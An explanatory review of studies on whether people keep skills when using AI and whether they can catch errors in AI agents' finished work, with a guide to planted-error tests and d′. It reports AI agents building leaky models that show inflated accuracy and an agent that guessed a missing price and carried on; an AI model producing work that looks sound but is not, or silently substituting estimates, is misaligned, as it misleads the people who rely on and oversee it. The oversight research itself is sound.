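The early trials for this experiment show how hard it can be to keep people from using AI on a test. In the first, 35 per cent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could confirm from screen recordings that people followed the rules. Wiles and colleagues told their consultants not to use ChatGPT for the final quiz. If some used it anyway, the quiz results would have understated any difference between the groups.

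### Help now and ability later in cancer diagnosis

In these two experiments, people learned and worked at the same time. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated learning from working in an experiment with 336 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. At a teaching hospital in China, the trainees attended a lecture on lung disease and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. They then classified 30 chest scans as benign or malignant. The correct answers came from tissue examined after surgery or from three years of follow-up.

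An AI system could help in the workshop, during the diagnosis, in both or in neither, and the researchers randomly assigned 84 trainees to each combination. In the workshop, the AI outlined the suspicious spot on the scan, estimated the chance of cancer and listed seven measured features. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses.

| | Diagnosed without AI | Diagnosed with AI |
|---|---|---|
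| Trained without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

For trainees who had trained without AI, having it during the diagnosis added 7.7 points, an immediate gain that required no learning. For those who diagnosed without AI, having trained with it added 3.2 points, which is an improvement in their own ability. This second effect is small and uncertain (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3 points). If He and colleagues had compared only the group that had AI throughout with the group that never had it, they would have found a gain of 13.5 points but could not have told how much of it would remain without the AI.

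The kind of mistakes people made also changed, which the accuracy figures don't show. Compared with trainees who never had AI, those who had it only during the diagnosis raised fewer false alarms about cancer but also caught fewer of the cancers (71 per cent against 79 per cent).

The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, or 83 per cent, so a trainee who copied it every time would have scored above the average of all four groups. The five scans it got wrong show how trainees responded to natural errors, which the AI made by itself. Those who had trained without AI rejected 67 per cent of its wrong diagnoses and 23 per cent of its correct ones. For those who had trained with AI, the figures were 66 and 16 per cent. Training with AI made trainees less likely to reject correct diagnoses but no better at catching wrong ones.

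He and colleagues also report an analysis in which the trainees who had trained with AI did reject wrong advice more often (81 per cent against 71 per cent). It counts the AI as predicting cancer only if it gave a probability of at least 95 per cent, which raises the AI's errors from five to 13. So if the AI gave a cancer an 80 per cent probability, the AI counts as having missed the cancer, and a trainee who agreed that it was probably cancer counts as having rejected wrong advice. Most of the added errors are of this kind, so the result is weak evidence that the training helped people catch mistakes.

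For a yes-or-no diagnosis, doing the task and checking the answer require nearly the same judgement. Someone who can tell from a scan that a spot is malignant can also tell that "benign" is wrong. Testing people's diagnoses without AI therefore comes fairly close to testing whether they can check an AI's diagnosis, though seeing the AI's answer first may still sway them. A forecast or a program has many parts that can be wrong, so the ability to build one is much weaker evidence that a person can find the fault in someone else's.

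In a second experiment with 240 other trainees, He and colleagues took the AI away after 15 of the 30 scans. Trainees who had its help until then got 87.7 per cent of the remaining scans right, against 77.8 per cent for trainees who had worked alone throughout. A third group, which had seen only the spot the AI marked and its estimated chance of cancer during training, got 82.4 per cent.

### Why the results point in different directions

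After working with AI, the programmers knew less but the medical trainees could do more. He et al. suggest that the trainees benefited because they still saw the whole scan and had to make their own diagnosis, whereas chatbot users can paste in an answer without looking at the problem. The trainees also had a reason to think hard, since the top 3 per cent won a cash prize. The AI's estimates may have worked like a mostly correct answer key, and the control group practised without anything similar.

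Chatbots can help people learn too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes, supervised in person, to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the control group averaged 56.3 per cent, and students who had been allowed to use AI averaged 7.2 points more. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they also wrote better essays without AI.

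The instructions may explain part of the contrast with the programmers. Contractor and Reyes told the students that their main task was to learn and tied their pay to performance. The programmers knew that a quiz would follow, but they received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could. Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by having it explain concepts. The 9 per cent who had it do the work for them handed in better essays than the control group in the first session, but that advantage was gone a week later. The students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one among the programmers.

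People whose work improves most with AI don't necessarily keep the largest gains when they work without it. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with 133 patent lawyers in which AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, the benefit was concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed no average gain.

A low score without AI can also reflect how hard people tried. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants who lost access to AI solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. A skipped problem counts as a failure even if the person could have solved it. Riva and colleagues point out that a drop right after people lose access to AI may partly reflect motivation or the sudden change in conditions. A second test some days later, as in Contractor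 and Reyes's experiment, is less prone to this problem and also shows how much people remember.

### Knowing the subject and spotting the error

Most of these tests measured what people knew or could do, so how far the results apply to checking depends on how closely checking is related to that knowledge or skill. One of BCG's quiz questions asked whether rescaling the data affects methods that compare cases by distance. It does. If a model groups customers by age in years and income in dollars, income will swamp age unless someone rescales the numbers. A consultant who answers correctly may still read through an AI agent's code and not notice that it never rescaled anything, because nothing in the code brings up rescaling the way the quiz question did.

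A knowledge quiz can also understate how well people can check work. BCG notes that most of its consultants regularly clean data with no-code tools, so they knew what correct output should look like even if they could not write Python. Such a consultant might fail the Python question but still notice that a customer appears twice in the final list.

The debugging questions were the closest these experiments came to testing checking, because the programmers had to find what was wrong with a piece of code. But someone who knows that a question is about a bug will look for one, and a quiz with only faulty code cannot measure how often people reject code that works.

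*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a question closer to office life. People first wrote an email about a business problem, with or without AI. They then had to imagine that their boss had not read it yet and asked them directly what caused the problem. They answered without AI and were paid according to their answers. This test can reveal that someone handed in an explanation they did not understand, but not whether they would have noticed if the explanation had been wrong.

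*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) proposes a way to test checking skills. It compares several experiments of this kind, including Shen and Tamkin's, and concludes that none can replace a delayed test of verification. In such a test, the analysts might receive a few forecasts weeks later, some leaky and some sound, and have to decide without the agent which ones to send back.

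## Can people judge a whole piece of work that an AI agent has done for them?

A quiz question or a single chest scan is a poor substitute for a complete analysis by an AI agent, where a mistake could be anywhere. Ma and colleagues therefore gave their 20 professionals a whole project to do with an agent. They then asked the same people to improve a flawed plan and criticise a flawed notebook without the agent.

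The participants were five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers, all from one large technology company. The project came from a test that a US software company had used to hire data scientists. Applicants had several days and no AI, while the participants had 30 minutes and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, running as an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ma and colleagues chose a task that neither a person nor the AI could do adequately alone in 30 minutes.

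The participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data on working habits such as hours spent in meetings. In a notebook, they had to recommend a type of model, run it from start to finish, show example results and discuss what it would take to put the model into use. They learned from the brief that the data did not record who had left, and that they had to construct or simulate the missing column.

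### Label leakage

To learn who is likely to leave, a model needs data on employees' working habits and on whether each employee left. Data scientists call this outcome the label. If the data has no labels, an agent has to make them up using only the columns on working habits. For example, it might label anyone who works more than ten hours a week outside office hours as having left.

| Employee | Weekly hours outside office time | Label the agent made up | Model's prediction | What really happened |
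|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | Left | Left | Stayed |
| B | 3 | Stayed | Stayed | Left |
| C | 12 | Left | Left | Left |
| D | 6 | Stayed | Stayed | Stayed |

If the agent also gives the model the weekly hours as an input, the model will learn the ten-hour cut-off and match every label, so the notebook will report 100 per cent accuracy. The model is right about what happened only half the time, but nobody can see that because the last column is not in the data. This mistake, where a model's inputs contain the information that produced the label, is called label leakage.

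Testing the model on employees it has never seen does not help here, because the agent's rule gives a label to every employee and the model would still score 100 per cent. The leaky sales forecast was different, since the analyst could have fixed it by keeping the test weeks out of the fitting. Leaving out the columns used in the rule does help, as does building the label from a later week than the inputs. Even then, the accuracy only measures how well the model predicts an invented outcome, and a careful author would add that only real records of departures can show whether the model works.

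AI systems that write machine-learning code seem prone to several kinds of leakage. When Ma and colleagues tested the task beforehand, an agent given only the brief would build the label from the model's own inputs and report an accuracy of about 90 per cent or more. The task therefore elicits the leak without anyone having to plant it. *SemPipes* (2026) describes leakage in code from two other systems, AIDE and CatDB. A quick, incomplete look suggested that both reproduce leaks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The system in *MLE-STAR* (2025) has a second agent that looks for improper use of test data before any code runs, but such a check could still pass a notebook whose label comes from the model's inputs.

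Human experts make similar mistakes. *REFORMS* mentions a prominent paper on predicting high blood pressure that had leakage because its inputs gave away the answer, as would happen if a model could see who takes blood-pressure tablets. Kapoor and Narayanan's count of published papers with leakage has since grown to 648 in 30 fields, according to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026).

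### Separate scores for completeness, validity and understanding

Ma and colleagues gave 0, 1 or 2 points for each of the notebook's four required parts, and the same for each of four questions about validity:

- Did the notebook explain what the missing label meant for the results?
- Was the made-up label plausible?
- Did the model avoid label leakage?
- Was the test of the model sound?

A notebook with label leakage could therefore still earn three-quarters of the marks for validity, so an average of 50 per cent does not mean that half the notebooks were right.

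Two researchers with data-science expertise graded the notebooks with help from a language model, which proposed a score for each item. They corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the label leakage item, because the model sometimes missed the leak.

The understanding score came from what participants said while they worked and in an interview afterwards. The researchers noted whether each person knew that the data had no label, what model they had built, what its label and inputs consisted of, and whether it had a leak. This score is a closer measure of validation capability than a grade for the notebook, but it covers only what people knew about their own work. Someone who could not recall how the agent had made the label might still have recognised the problem if a colleague had shown them the two lines of code side by side.

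Label leakage appeared in 11 of the 20 notebooks, or 11 of the 15 that had a trained model and so could have had a leak. None of the 11 participants who produced these notebooks noticed it, although the study classed four of them as experts. Only two participants showed that they had noticed or deliberately avoided a leak, and both were data scientists.

No novice noticed the circularity. Nine novices trained a model, and two of those models had no label leakage, but neither of the novices who built them showed any awareness of the problem. They might also have submitted a model with leakage.

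### Finishing more and understanding less

The seven participants with the highest understanding scores had notebooks that were 30 per cent complete on average, compared with 76 per cent for the 11 with lower scores. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, even in groups this small (*p* = 0.015). The notebooks of those who understood more were somewhat more valid, at 62 against 51 per cent, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

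Two designers, both novices, handed in notebooks that were 100 per cent complete but scored zero for understanding. They had not realised that the data lacked a label and could not explain how their models worked. One sent the agent only two prompts. The first gave the whole brief and asked for a plan, and the second listed the required parts and asked whether the notebook had them all. The other designer tried to read the agent's work line by line and read most of its replies aloud, but understood no more at the end. A third novice had agents criticise each other's work and also finished everything without discovering the leak.

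At the other extreme, a data scientist with a perfect understanding score completed only 12.5 per cent of the task. Participants who made more of the decisions themselves tended to finish less (a correlation of −0.59) and understand more (0.73).

Experts averaged 51 per cent for understanding and novices 22 per cent. But three of the eight experts scored zero, so expertise didn't ensure that people who handed over all the work understood it. One data scientist gave the work to three subagents (agents that each do part of a job) and ran out of time to review the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," he said, adding that this was how he usually worked.

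Participants' confidence in their notebooks did not indicate how good the notebooks were. Those who had said beforehand that they trusted AI with such work were more confident in their finished notebook (a correlation of 0.68), but graders did not find their notebooks more complete or more valid.

The time limit may have created much of the trade-off between finishing and understanding. Participants had 30 minutes, so asking the agent what a column meant left them less time for the next section. Job applicants had several days and could have explored the data first and still finished. The scoring may also have widened the gap. Participants who never reached a stage received no mark for understanding it, so those who had built little had less to explain, while those who finished everything had to account for a model, a label and a set of inputs that the agent had produced in a few minutes.

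The split into experts and novices is also rough. It is based on how participants rated their own experience and confidence in seven data-science skills and how often they used AI for those skills, and nobody tested what they knew. The eight experts included all five data scientists in the study, along with two product managers and a software engineer. The study covered 20 volunteers from one firm, one task and one agent, and Ma and colleagues call their findings "hypothesis-generating". The averages could change a lot with other people or more time. But the 11 unnoticed leaks still show that professionals can hand in this error without knowing it, even after reading a brief that names the gap in the data. Eight of the 20 could not correctly say afterwards whether the data had a label.

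### Eight planted errors and no agent

The two tasks without AI come closer to testing ability than the main task, in which participants no longer had to produce the analysis themselves. Participants had about 30 minutes for these two tasks, which used the same data to answer new questions. One question was which employees use Copilot, and the other was whether Copilot use is associated with time spent in meetings or on email.

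Ma and colleagues told 20 participants that their AI agent had produced a plan and a finished notebook, and asked whether each was good. Participants edited the plan with tracked changes. After reading the notebook, they wrote the next prompt they would send to the agent, including their criticisms. The researchers had planted eight errors, five in both documents and three only in the notebook. The table shows how many participants raised each error.

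| Planted error | In the plan | In the notebook | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops everyone who never uses Copilot, so there is no comparison group | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Measures use by active days alone, although other measures are available | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Compares departments but not levels of seniority | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Shows correlations to managers as a bar chart | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Treats any correlation above 0.3 as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
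| Scales a chart so that tiny differences look large | not included | 3 | 3 |
| Describes a cleaning step that the code does not perform | not included | 0 | 0 |
| Never states that the correlations were close to zero | not included | 0 | 0 |

On average, participants pointed out 2.7 of the eight errors. They did best on choices that the documents described openly, such as dropping the people who never used Copilot, and worst where they had to compare a statement with the evidence for it. For example, the correlations in the notebook were about −0.005, which means that Copilot use and meeting time were practically unrelated. The text below them explained what a high or a negative correlation would mean but didn't mention that there was practically no correlation. None of the 20 participants, five of whom were data scientists, pointed this out.

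Part of this contrast comes from the design, because participants had two chances to raise the five errors that were in both documents and only one to raise the other three. In the notebook alone, they raised the five openly described errors 28 per cent of the time and the three that needed a comparison 5 per cent of the time. The gap is still wide, but it is based on only eight errors.

The table also shows why a missed error is weak evidence that someone could not have recognised it. Twelve people objected to dropping the non-users when they edited the plan, but only three of them objected again when they saw the same choice in the notebook minutes later. Across the five shared errors, participants made 39 correct objections to the plan and repeated 16 of them for the notebook. Those who did not object again may have thought one objection was enough, run short of time, or found the same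 choice harder to spot in a notebook than in a plan.

The catch rates have several limitations. Neither document had a version without planted errors, and Ma and colleagues counted only the planted errors that people raised, not false alarms. One author did all the grading. Some of the planted errors are matters of judgement, because a sensible analyst might prefer a simple bar chart or a single measure of use. None of the eight planted errors was label leakage, so the tasks can't show whether the 11 people who handed in a leak would have found one in someone else's notebook. Ma and colleagues also caution that they could not validate the tasks as stand-ins for how people worked with the agent.

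### Checking that the files are there

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, recorded what people do when they review an agent's finished work. The 20 participants, aged 18 to 32, used AI agents at least once a week. Each reviewed two or three office tasks, none of which the agent had completed successfully, for a total of 46 reviews. For each task, they read a workplace scenario and the prompt, watched a replay of the agent at work, opened the results and judged whether the agent had succeeded.

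To get real errors, Wu and colleagues wrote several prompts for each task, ran the agent and picked runs that had gone wrong. In two of the four tasks, the agent made the mistake. In one, it treated a fictional place on a job applicant's CV as European, and in the other, it added all of a shop's customer reviews to a spreadsheet that already held some of them. In the remaining two tasks, the prompt was faulty. One prompt mixed up which news articles should go to a chat channel and which to a spreadsheet, and the other left out an instruction to list non-fiction books separately. To find these errors, participants had to compare the results with the scenario, because an agent can follow a faulty prompt exactly and still produce the wrong result.

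For half the reviews, participants also had a diagram of the steps the agent had taken, which they could open to see each step's inputs and outputs. They judged 15 of 23 runs correctly with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. Wu and colleagues used screen recordings to sort the reviews by how participants had checked the agent's work.

| How the participant checked | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
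| No checking observed | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the results | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both but did not compare them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared sources, such as the prompt and the results | 17 of 23 |

People who looked only at the results often checked that the expected files and entries existed, but not that their contents were right. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final spreadsheet, one of them marked "fit", and assumed that the agent had done its job. The participant compared this to reading a bank statement, where you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry. Another did not check the final spreadsheet because it was long.

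Comparing sources was much more successful, which fits what Ma and colleagues found. Their participants would have needed to compare the number −0.005 with the paragraph meant to interpret it. But the people in Wu's experiment chose how to check. Those who already suspected a mistake had more reason to compare the prompt with the results, so some may have done so only after noticing the mistake. The evidence for the diagram's effect is stronger, because Wu and colleagues decided who saw it for which task.

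How much the diagram helped depended on the error. With the diagram, five of six people noticed that the news articles had gone to the wrong places, compared with one of six without it. The diagram showed each group of articles going to the wrong destination. It helped less with the fictional town on the CV, which three of six people noticed with the diagram and two of six without it, because a diagram of steps cannot show that a town does not exist. Only two of six people with the diagram noticed the problem with the customer reviews, and nobody without it did.

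Because every run contained an error, we can't tell whether the diagram made people better at recognising bad work or just more suspicious of all work. Distinguishing the two would require error-free runs as well, so that people's sensitivity (their ability to tell bad work from good) could be calculated.

### An estimated price

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The experiments used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a log of its actions with screenshots.

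In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family with two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one and carried on. Three of the six participants affected noticed the estimate.

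None of those three reached the right answer. Ticket prices differed from day to day, and one person wanted to use the average price, another the highest and the third the weekend price. They had suspected and located the error but could not correct it. Six people are too few to estimate how often users miss errors like this, particularly as they had two other tasks running. Some participants also saw a warning sign and ignored it. One said "I'm just gonna trust it" after remarking that the agent was not on the official website.

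The other two experiments included correct answers as well as wrong ones. In the second, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

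Wu's diagram succeeded with a different kind of error, so the two results need not conflict. A diagram can reveal a missing branch or a wrong destination, but it is less useful when the plan is sensible and the agent carries out one step badly. A box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it, so the reader has to open the box to tell.

In the third experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the checklist to the agent's full log and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with either display, two right and two wrong, and could search the web. Overall accuracy rose from 73 per cent with the ordinary display to 77 per cent with the linked one, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful.

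The reported averages imply that this small gain came entirely from correct answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary display and none with the new one. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence in that judgement was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, against 3.6 with the ordinary one.

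## How is an experiment with planted errors designed and scored?

In a planted-error experiment, people judge a mix of clean cases and cases with planted errors. Specialists have checked the clean cases for the errors under study. For example, to test whether analysts can judge sales forecasts, an experimenter could collect 40 sound forecasts, add the test weeks to the data used to fit 20 of them, and ask each analyst which ones to send back.

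### From software faults to journal manuscripts

The method comes from software testing, where engineers planted faults in a program to estimate how many others it contained. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills and compares it to the way biologists count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then fish again. If a fifth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

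Suppose an engineer plants 20 faults, and testers find 15 of them along with 30 natural ones. The testers found 75 per cent of the planted faults. If they also found 75 per cent of the natural ones, the program had about 40 natural faults, of which ten are still undiscovered:

natural faults ≈ natural faults found × (faults planted ÷ planted faults found) = 30 × (20 ÷ 15) = 40

The estimate is right only if planted and natural faults are equally easy to find. If the natural faults were harder to find and the testers found only half of them, the program had 60 natural faults.

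Small counts also make the estimate unreliable. In an example from the Air Force report, a program has 80 natural faults and 20 planted ones, and a tester finds 25 faults in total. If five of those are planted, the formula gives the correct answer of 80. If six are planted, it gives 63, and if four are, it gives 105. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate confidence limits for Mills's method. In the example where 15 of the 20 planted faults were found, the estimate could range from roughly 34 to 57 natural faults because of chance in detecting the planted faults alone.

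In an experiment on checking, the 75 per cent is the result because it describes the testers, whereas an engineer uses it to learn about the program.

Medical journals used planted errors in this way to study peer review, in which other researchers assess a manuscript before publication. In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee and colleagues (1998) tested whether reviewers do better if they don't know who wrote a paper or if they have to sign their reports. They added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. Neither change made a detectable difference. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and according to an earlier summary in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, nobody commented on more than five.

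*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer was due to assess three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. On average, they reported 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They most often noticed a biased method of assigning participants to groups. More than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned this error, against fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not.

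The reviewers may have noticed more errors than they reported. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a scientist described reviewing a BMJ manuscript without knowing that it contained eight planted errors. The scientist had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the journal wanted. That review would have scored at most three out of eight, even if the scientist could have found more. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the trial's first report, also acknowledges that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper.

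The BMJ trial also had no clean papers. Some reviewers received short training before the second paper, either through self-teaching or in a workshop. These reviewers reported about three of the paper's major errors, while untrained reviewers reported 2.1. After self-teaching, 92 per cent of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 84 per cent after a workshop and 76 per cent without training. All three papers deserved rejection, so these figures don't show whether training would have made reviewers reject sound papers more often.

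### Building the test

The experimenter first decides which classes of error to test. As Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, planted errors measure only how well people detect the classes of error that were planted. "Leakage" may be too broad a class for the forecasts. One leaky forecast comes from a model fitted to the test weeks, and another from a model that uses an input nobody would have known at the time, such as the number of items customers later returned. An analyst may catch every leak of one kind and none of the other, so the test needs several examples of each. In *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, a trial with trainee doctors, each manuscript contained ten planted errors, chosen to match a set curriculum in statistics and research methods.

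Next, specialists have to confirm that the clean cases are clean. Two of them could independently read the code behind each forecast, then settle any disagreement before the forecast enters the test. If they overlook a natural leak, an analyst who finds it will be wrongly scored as raising a false alarm. The forecasts that will receive a planted error need the same check, because an analyst might otherwise send one back for a natural error that the experimenter doesn't know about.

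The planted error should be the only sign that a case is flawed. If the experimenter changes the code so that it leaks but leaves the old accuracy figure in the report, an analyst can spot the mismatch without understanding leakage. Rerunning the code and regenerating the report avoids this. The test should also include some sound forecasts with very low errors, perhaps for shops with steady sales, so that analysts can't succeed by sending back every forecast that looks too good.

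Removing every clue to a paper's origin can be difficult. For the BMJ trial, Schroter and colleagues took published papers, removed the authors' names and changed the titles and any reference to where the study took place. Some reviewers still traced the originals, and either assumed the paper must be good because it had been published or realised that someone had tampered with it and checked it more closely. The trial with trainee doctors used articles from 2004 to 2007 to reduce the chance that the trainees had read them.

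Some forecasts are harder to judge than others, so the experimenter can prepare a sound and a leaky version of each one and randomly assign each analyst only one of the two. Hits and false alarms then come from the same set of forecasts. The order of the forecasts should also vary between analysts. The BMJ reviewers all received the same three papers in the same order, so the rise from 2.58 to 3.0 errors found may reflect practice or an easier third paper.

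The experimenter also has to set the prevalence, the share of cases that contain an error. Half is convenient because the score depends on how people treat cases with and without errors. A prevalence of 5 per cent may be closer to an analyst's normal work, but including 20 leaky forecasts would then require 400 forecasts in total.

What participants hear beforehand can change how they check. Analysts who know that half the forecasts are leaky may keep sending forecasts back until they reach half, and those who know what kind of error to expect no longer have to think of it themselves. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study, and note that this could have made them try harder or less hard. In Godlee and colleagues' experiment, one of the five groups received the paper as an ordinary review and didn't know about the study, and its results did not differ significantly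 from the others'. But looking for faults is already a reviewer's job, so telling people about the test might matter more in an office where nobody expects the forecast to be wrong.

Finally, the experimenter chooses how participants respond. Requiring a yes-or-no verdict on every forecast prevents the problem in the letter to Times Higher Education, because an analyst can't stop after three. It also lets the experimenter count false alarms against a fixed number of sound forecasts. An open-ended review of a single manuscript has no fixed number of sound points that a reviewer could wrongly criticise.

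Rejecting a forecast shows only that an analyst suspected a mistake, so researchers can also ask the analyst to mark the faulty line, explain what is wrong and repair it, and score each step separately. Explanations need human graders, who should not know which group a participant was in. In the BMJ trial, two such graders counted the major errors that each review identified, and their counts agreed closely (a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is the maximum).

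### Hits, false alarms and d′

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 leaky and 100 sound forecasts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky forecasts sent back (hits) | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Sound forecasts sent back (false alarms) | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

Reviewer A catches more of the errors than Reviewer B but also sends back eight times as many sound forecasts. To compare them, we need separate measures of how well each reviewer distinguishes between flawed and sound forecasts and how readily each sends a forecast back.

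Signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), provides a way to do this. The theory assumes that each forecast seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Leaky forecasts seem more suspicious on average, but some clean ones seem more suspicious than some leaky ones. The reviewer sends back every forecast above a certain threshold of suspicion. Lowering that threshold catches more errors but also causes more false alarms.

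Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion that leaky and sound forecasts arouse, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into the point on a bell curve that has that share of the area below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84 per cent lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1.

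- For reviewer A, d′ = z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.10.
- For reviewer B, d′ = z(60%) − z(5%) = 0.25 − (−1.65), or about 1.90.

A d′ of 0 means that a reviewer cannot tell leaky forecasts from sound ones. These scores imply that if we gave each reviewer one forecast of each kind and asked which was leaky, A would choose correctly about 78 per cent of the time and B about 91 per cent.

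B is better than A at telling flawed forecasts from sound ones, and catches fewer errors only because of a stricter threshold. In MRC CBU's *Magnitudes of dprimes for true positives and false positive rates*, a lookup table from a research unit in Cambridge, a d′ of 1.90 with 40 per cent false alarms corresponds to 95 per cent hits, so B would catch 95 per cent of the errors if B sent back sound forecasts as often as A does. A would catch only about 29 per cent if A were as strict as B.

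A firm might still prefer the way A checks now. Out of 100 forecasts, five of them with leaks, A would catch four leaks and send back 38 sound forecasts, while B would catch three and send back about five. If one missed leak costs the firm more than rechecking 33 sound forecasts, A is more useful, although the firm would do better still to persuade B to flag forecasts more readily.

The share of correct verdicts can't replace d′, because it depends on how common leaky forecasts are. When half the forecasts are leaky, A is right 70 per cent of the time and B 77.5 per cent. If 90 per cent were leaky and both kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, A would be right 78 per cent of the time and B 63.5 per cent.

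Knowing whether people's sensitivity or their threshold has changed also helps in choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because they become less willing to reject an item, and a remedy for that would fail if they had instead become worse at telling good items from bad.

Mistakes in confirming the clean cases can distort the comparison. If ten of the 100 "sound" forecasts contained leaks the specialists had overlooked, B would send back about six of those ten and record 10 or 11 false alarms instead of five. B's d′ would fall from 1.90 to about 1.5, while A's would fall only from 1.10 to about 1.0. B, the better reviewer, loses more because the real leaks B catches are counted as false alarms.

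### When equal variance fails

The formula gives the same d′ at every threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of forecast and the two curves are equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width, or equal variance, particularly doubtful. It could easily fail in a planted-error test that mixes obvious errors with well-hidden ones. Some leaky forecasts would look terrible and others normal, so suspicion would vary more among leaky forecasts than among sound ones.

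Suppose the curve for leaky forecasts is one and a half times as wide as the curve for sound ones, and their averages are two of the sound curve's standard deviations apart. A reviewer who sends back 5 per cent of the sound forecasts will get a d′ of 1.88. If the same reviewer sends back 40 per cent of them, the d′ will be 1.42, although the reviewer's ability hasn't changed.

A and B have very different thresholds, so unequal variance could explain part of the difference between them. To explain all of it, though, the curve for leaky forecasts would have to be about 2.4 times as wide as the curve for sound ones.

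The experimenter can check whether the curves are equally wide by asking reviewers to rate each forecast from 1 (certainly sound) to 6 (certainly leaky). Yes-or-no verdicts can't show this. Counting only the sixes as flags gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, counting fives and sixes gives another, and so on. Plotting z of the hit rates against z of the false-alarm rates gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the two bell curves are equally wide. In the example above, the slope would be about 0.67. When the slope differs from 1, Gan and Gan recommend replacing d′ with an index that allows for unequal variance.

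The ratings can also be used to estimate the area under the ROC curve, a measure that doesn't require equal variance. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Stanislaw and Todorov generally prefer this estimate to d′ when the data allow it.

### How many cases a test needs

Even 200 verdicts from one person give only a rough estimate of d′. Gan and Gan consider reviewers who catch 50 per cent of errors with 5 per cent false alarms, which gives a d′ of 1.645. With 100 erroneous and 100 clean cases, the standard error (roughly how far chance typically moves the estimate) is about 0.25, so the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.1. At 5 per cent false alarms, that range runs from catching a third of errors to catching two-thirds.

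Adding clean cases helps most here. With 400 clean cases and 100 erroneous ones, the standard error falls to 0.16, whereas with 400 erroneous cases and 100 clean ones it is 0.22. This is because z changes quickly near 0 and 100 per cent. Three false alarms instead of five would raise d′ by 0.24, but 52 hits instead of 50 would raise it by only 0.05.

A test of this size may be practical for chest scans but not for an AI agent's finished projects. If an analyst needs ten minutes to judge a forecast, 200 forecasts take more than 33 hours. Ma and colleagues planted eight errors in a half-hour task and used no error-free documents, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results.

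The formula can fail to give a usable score when a test has only a few cases. Reviewer B sends back 5 per cent of sound forecasts in the long run, but would send back none in about 60 per cent of tests with ten sound forecasts. The false-alarm rate would then be zero, and because a bell curve never quite reaches zero, z would be minus infinity and d′ infinite.

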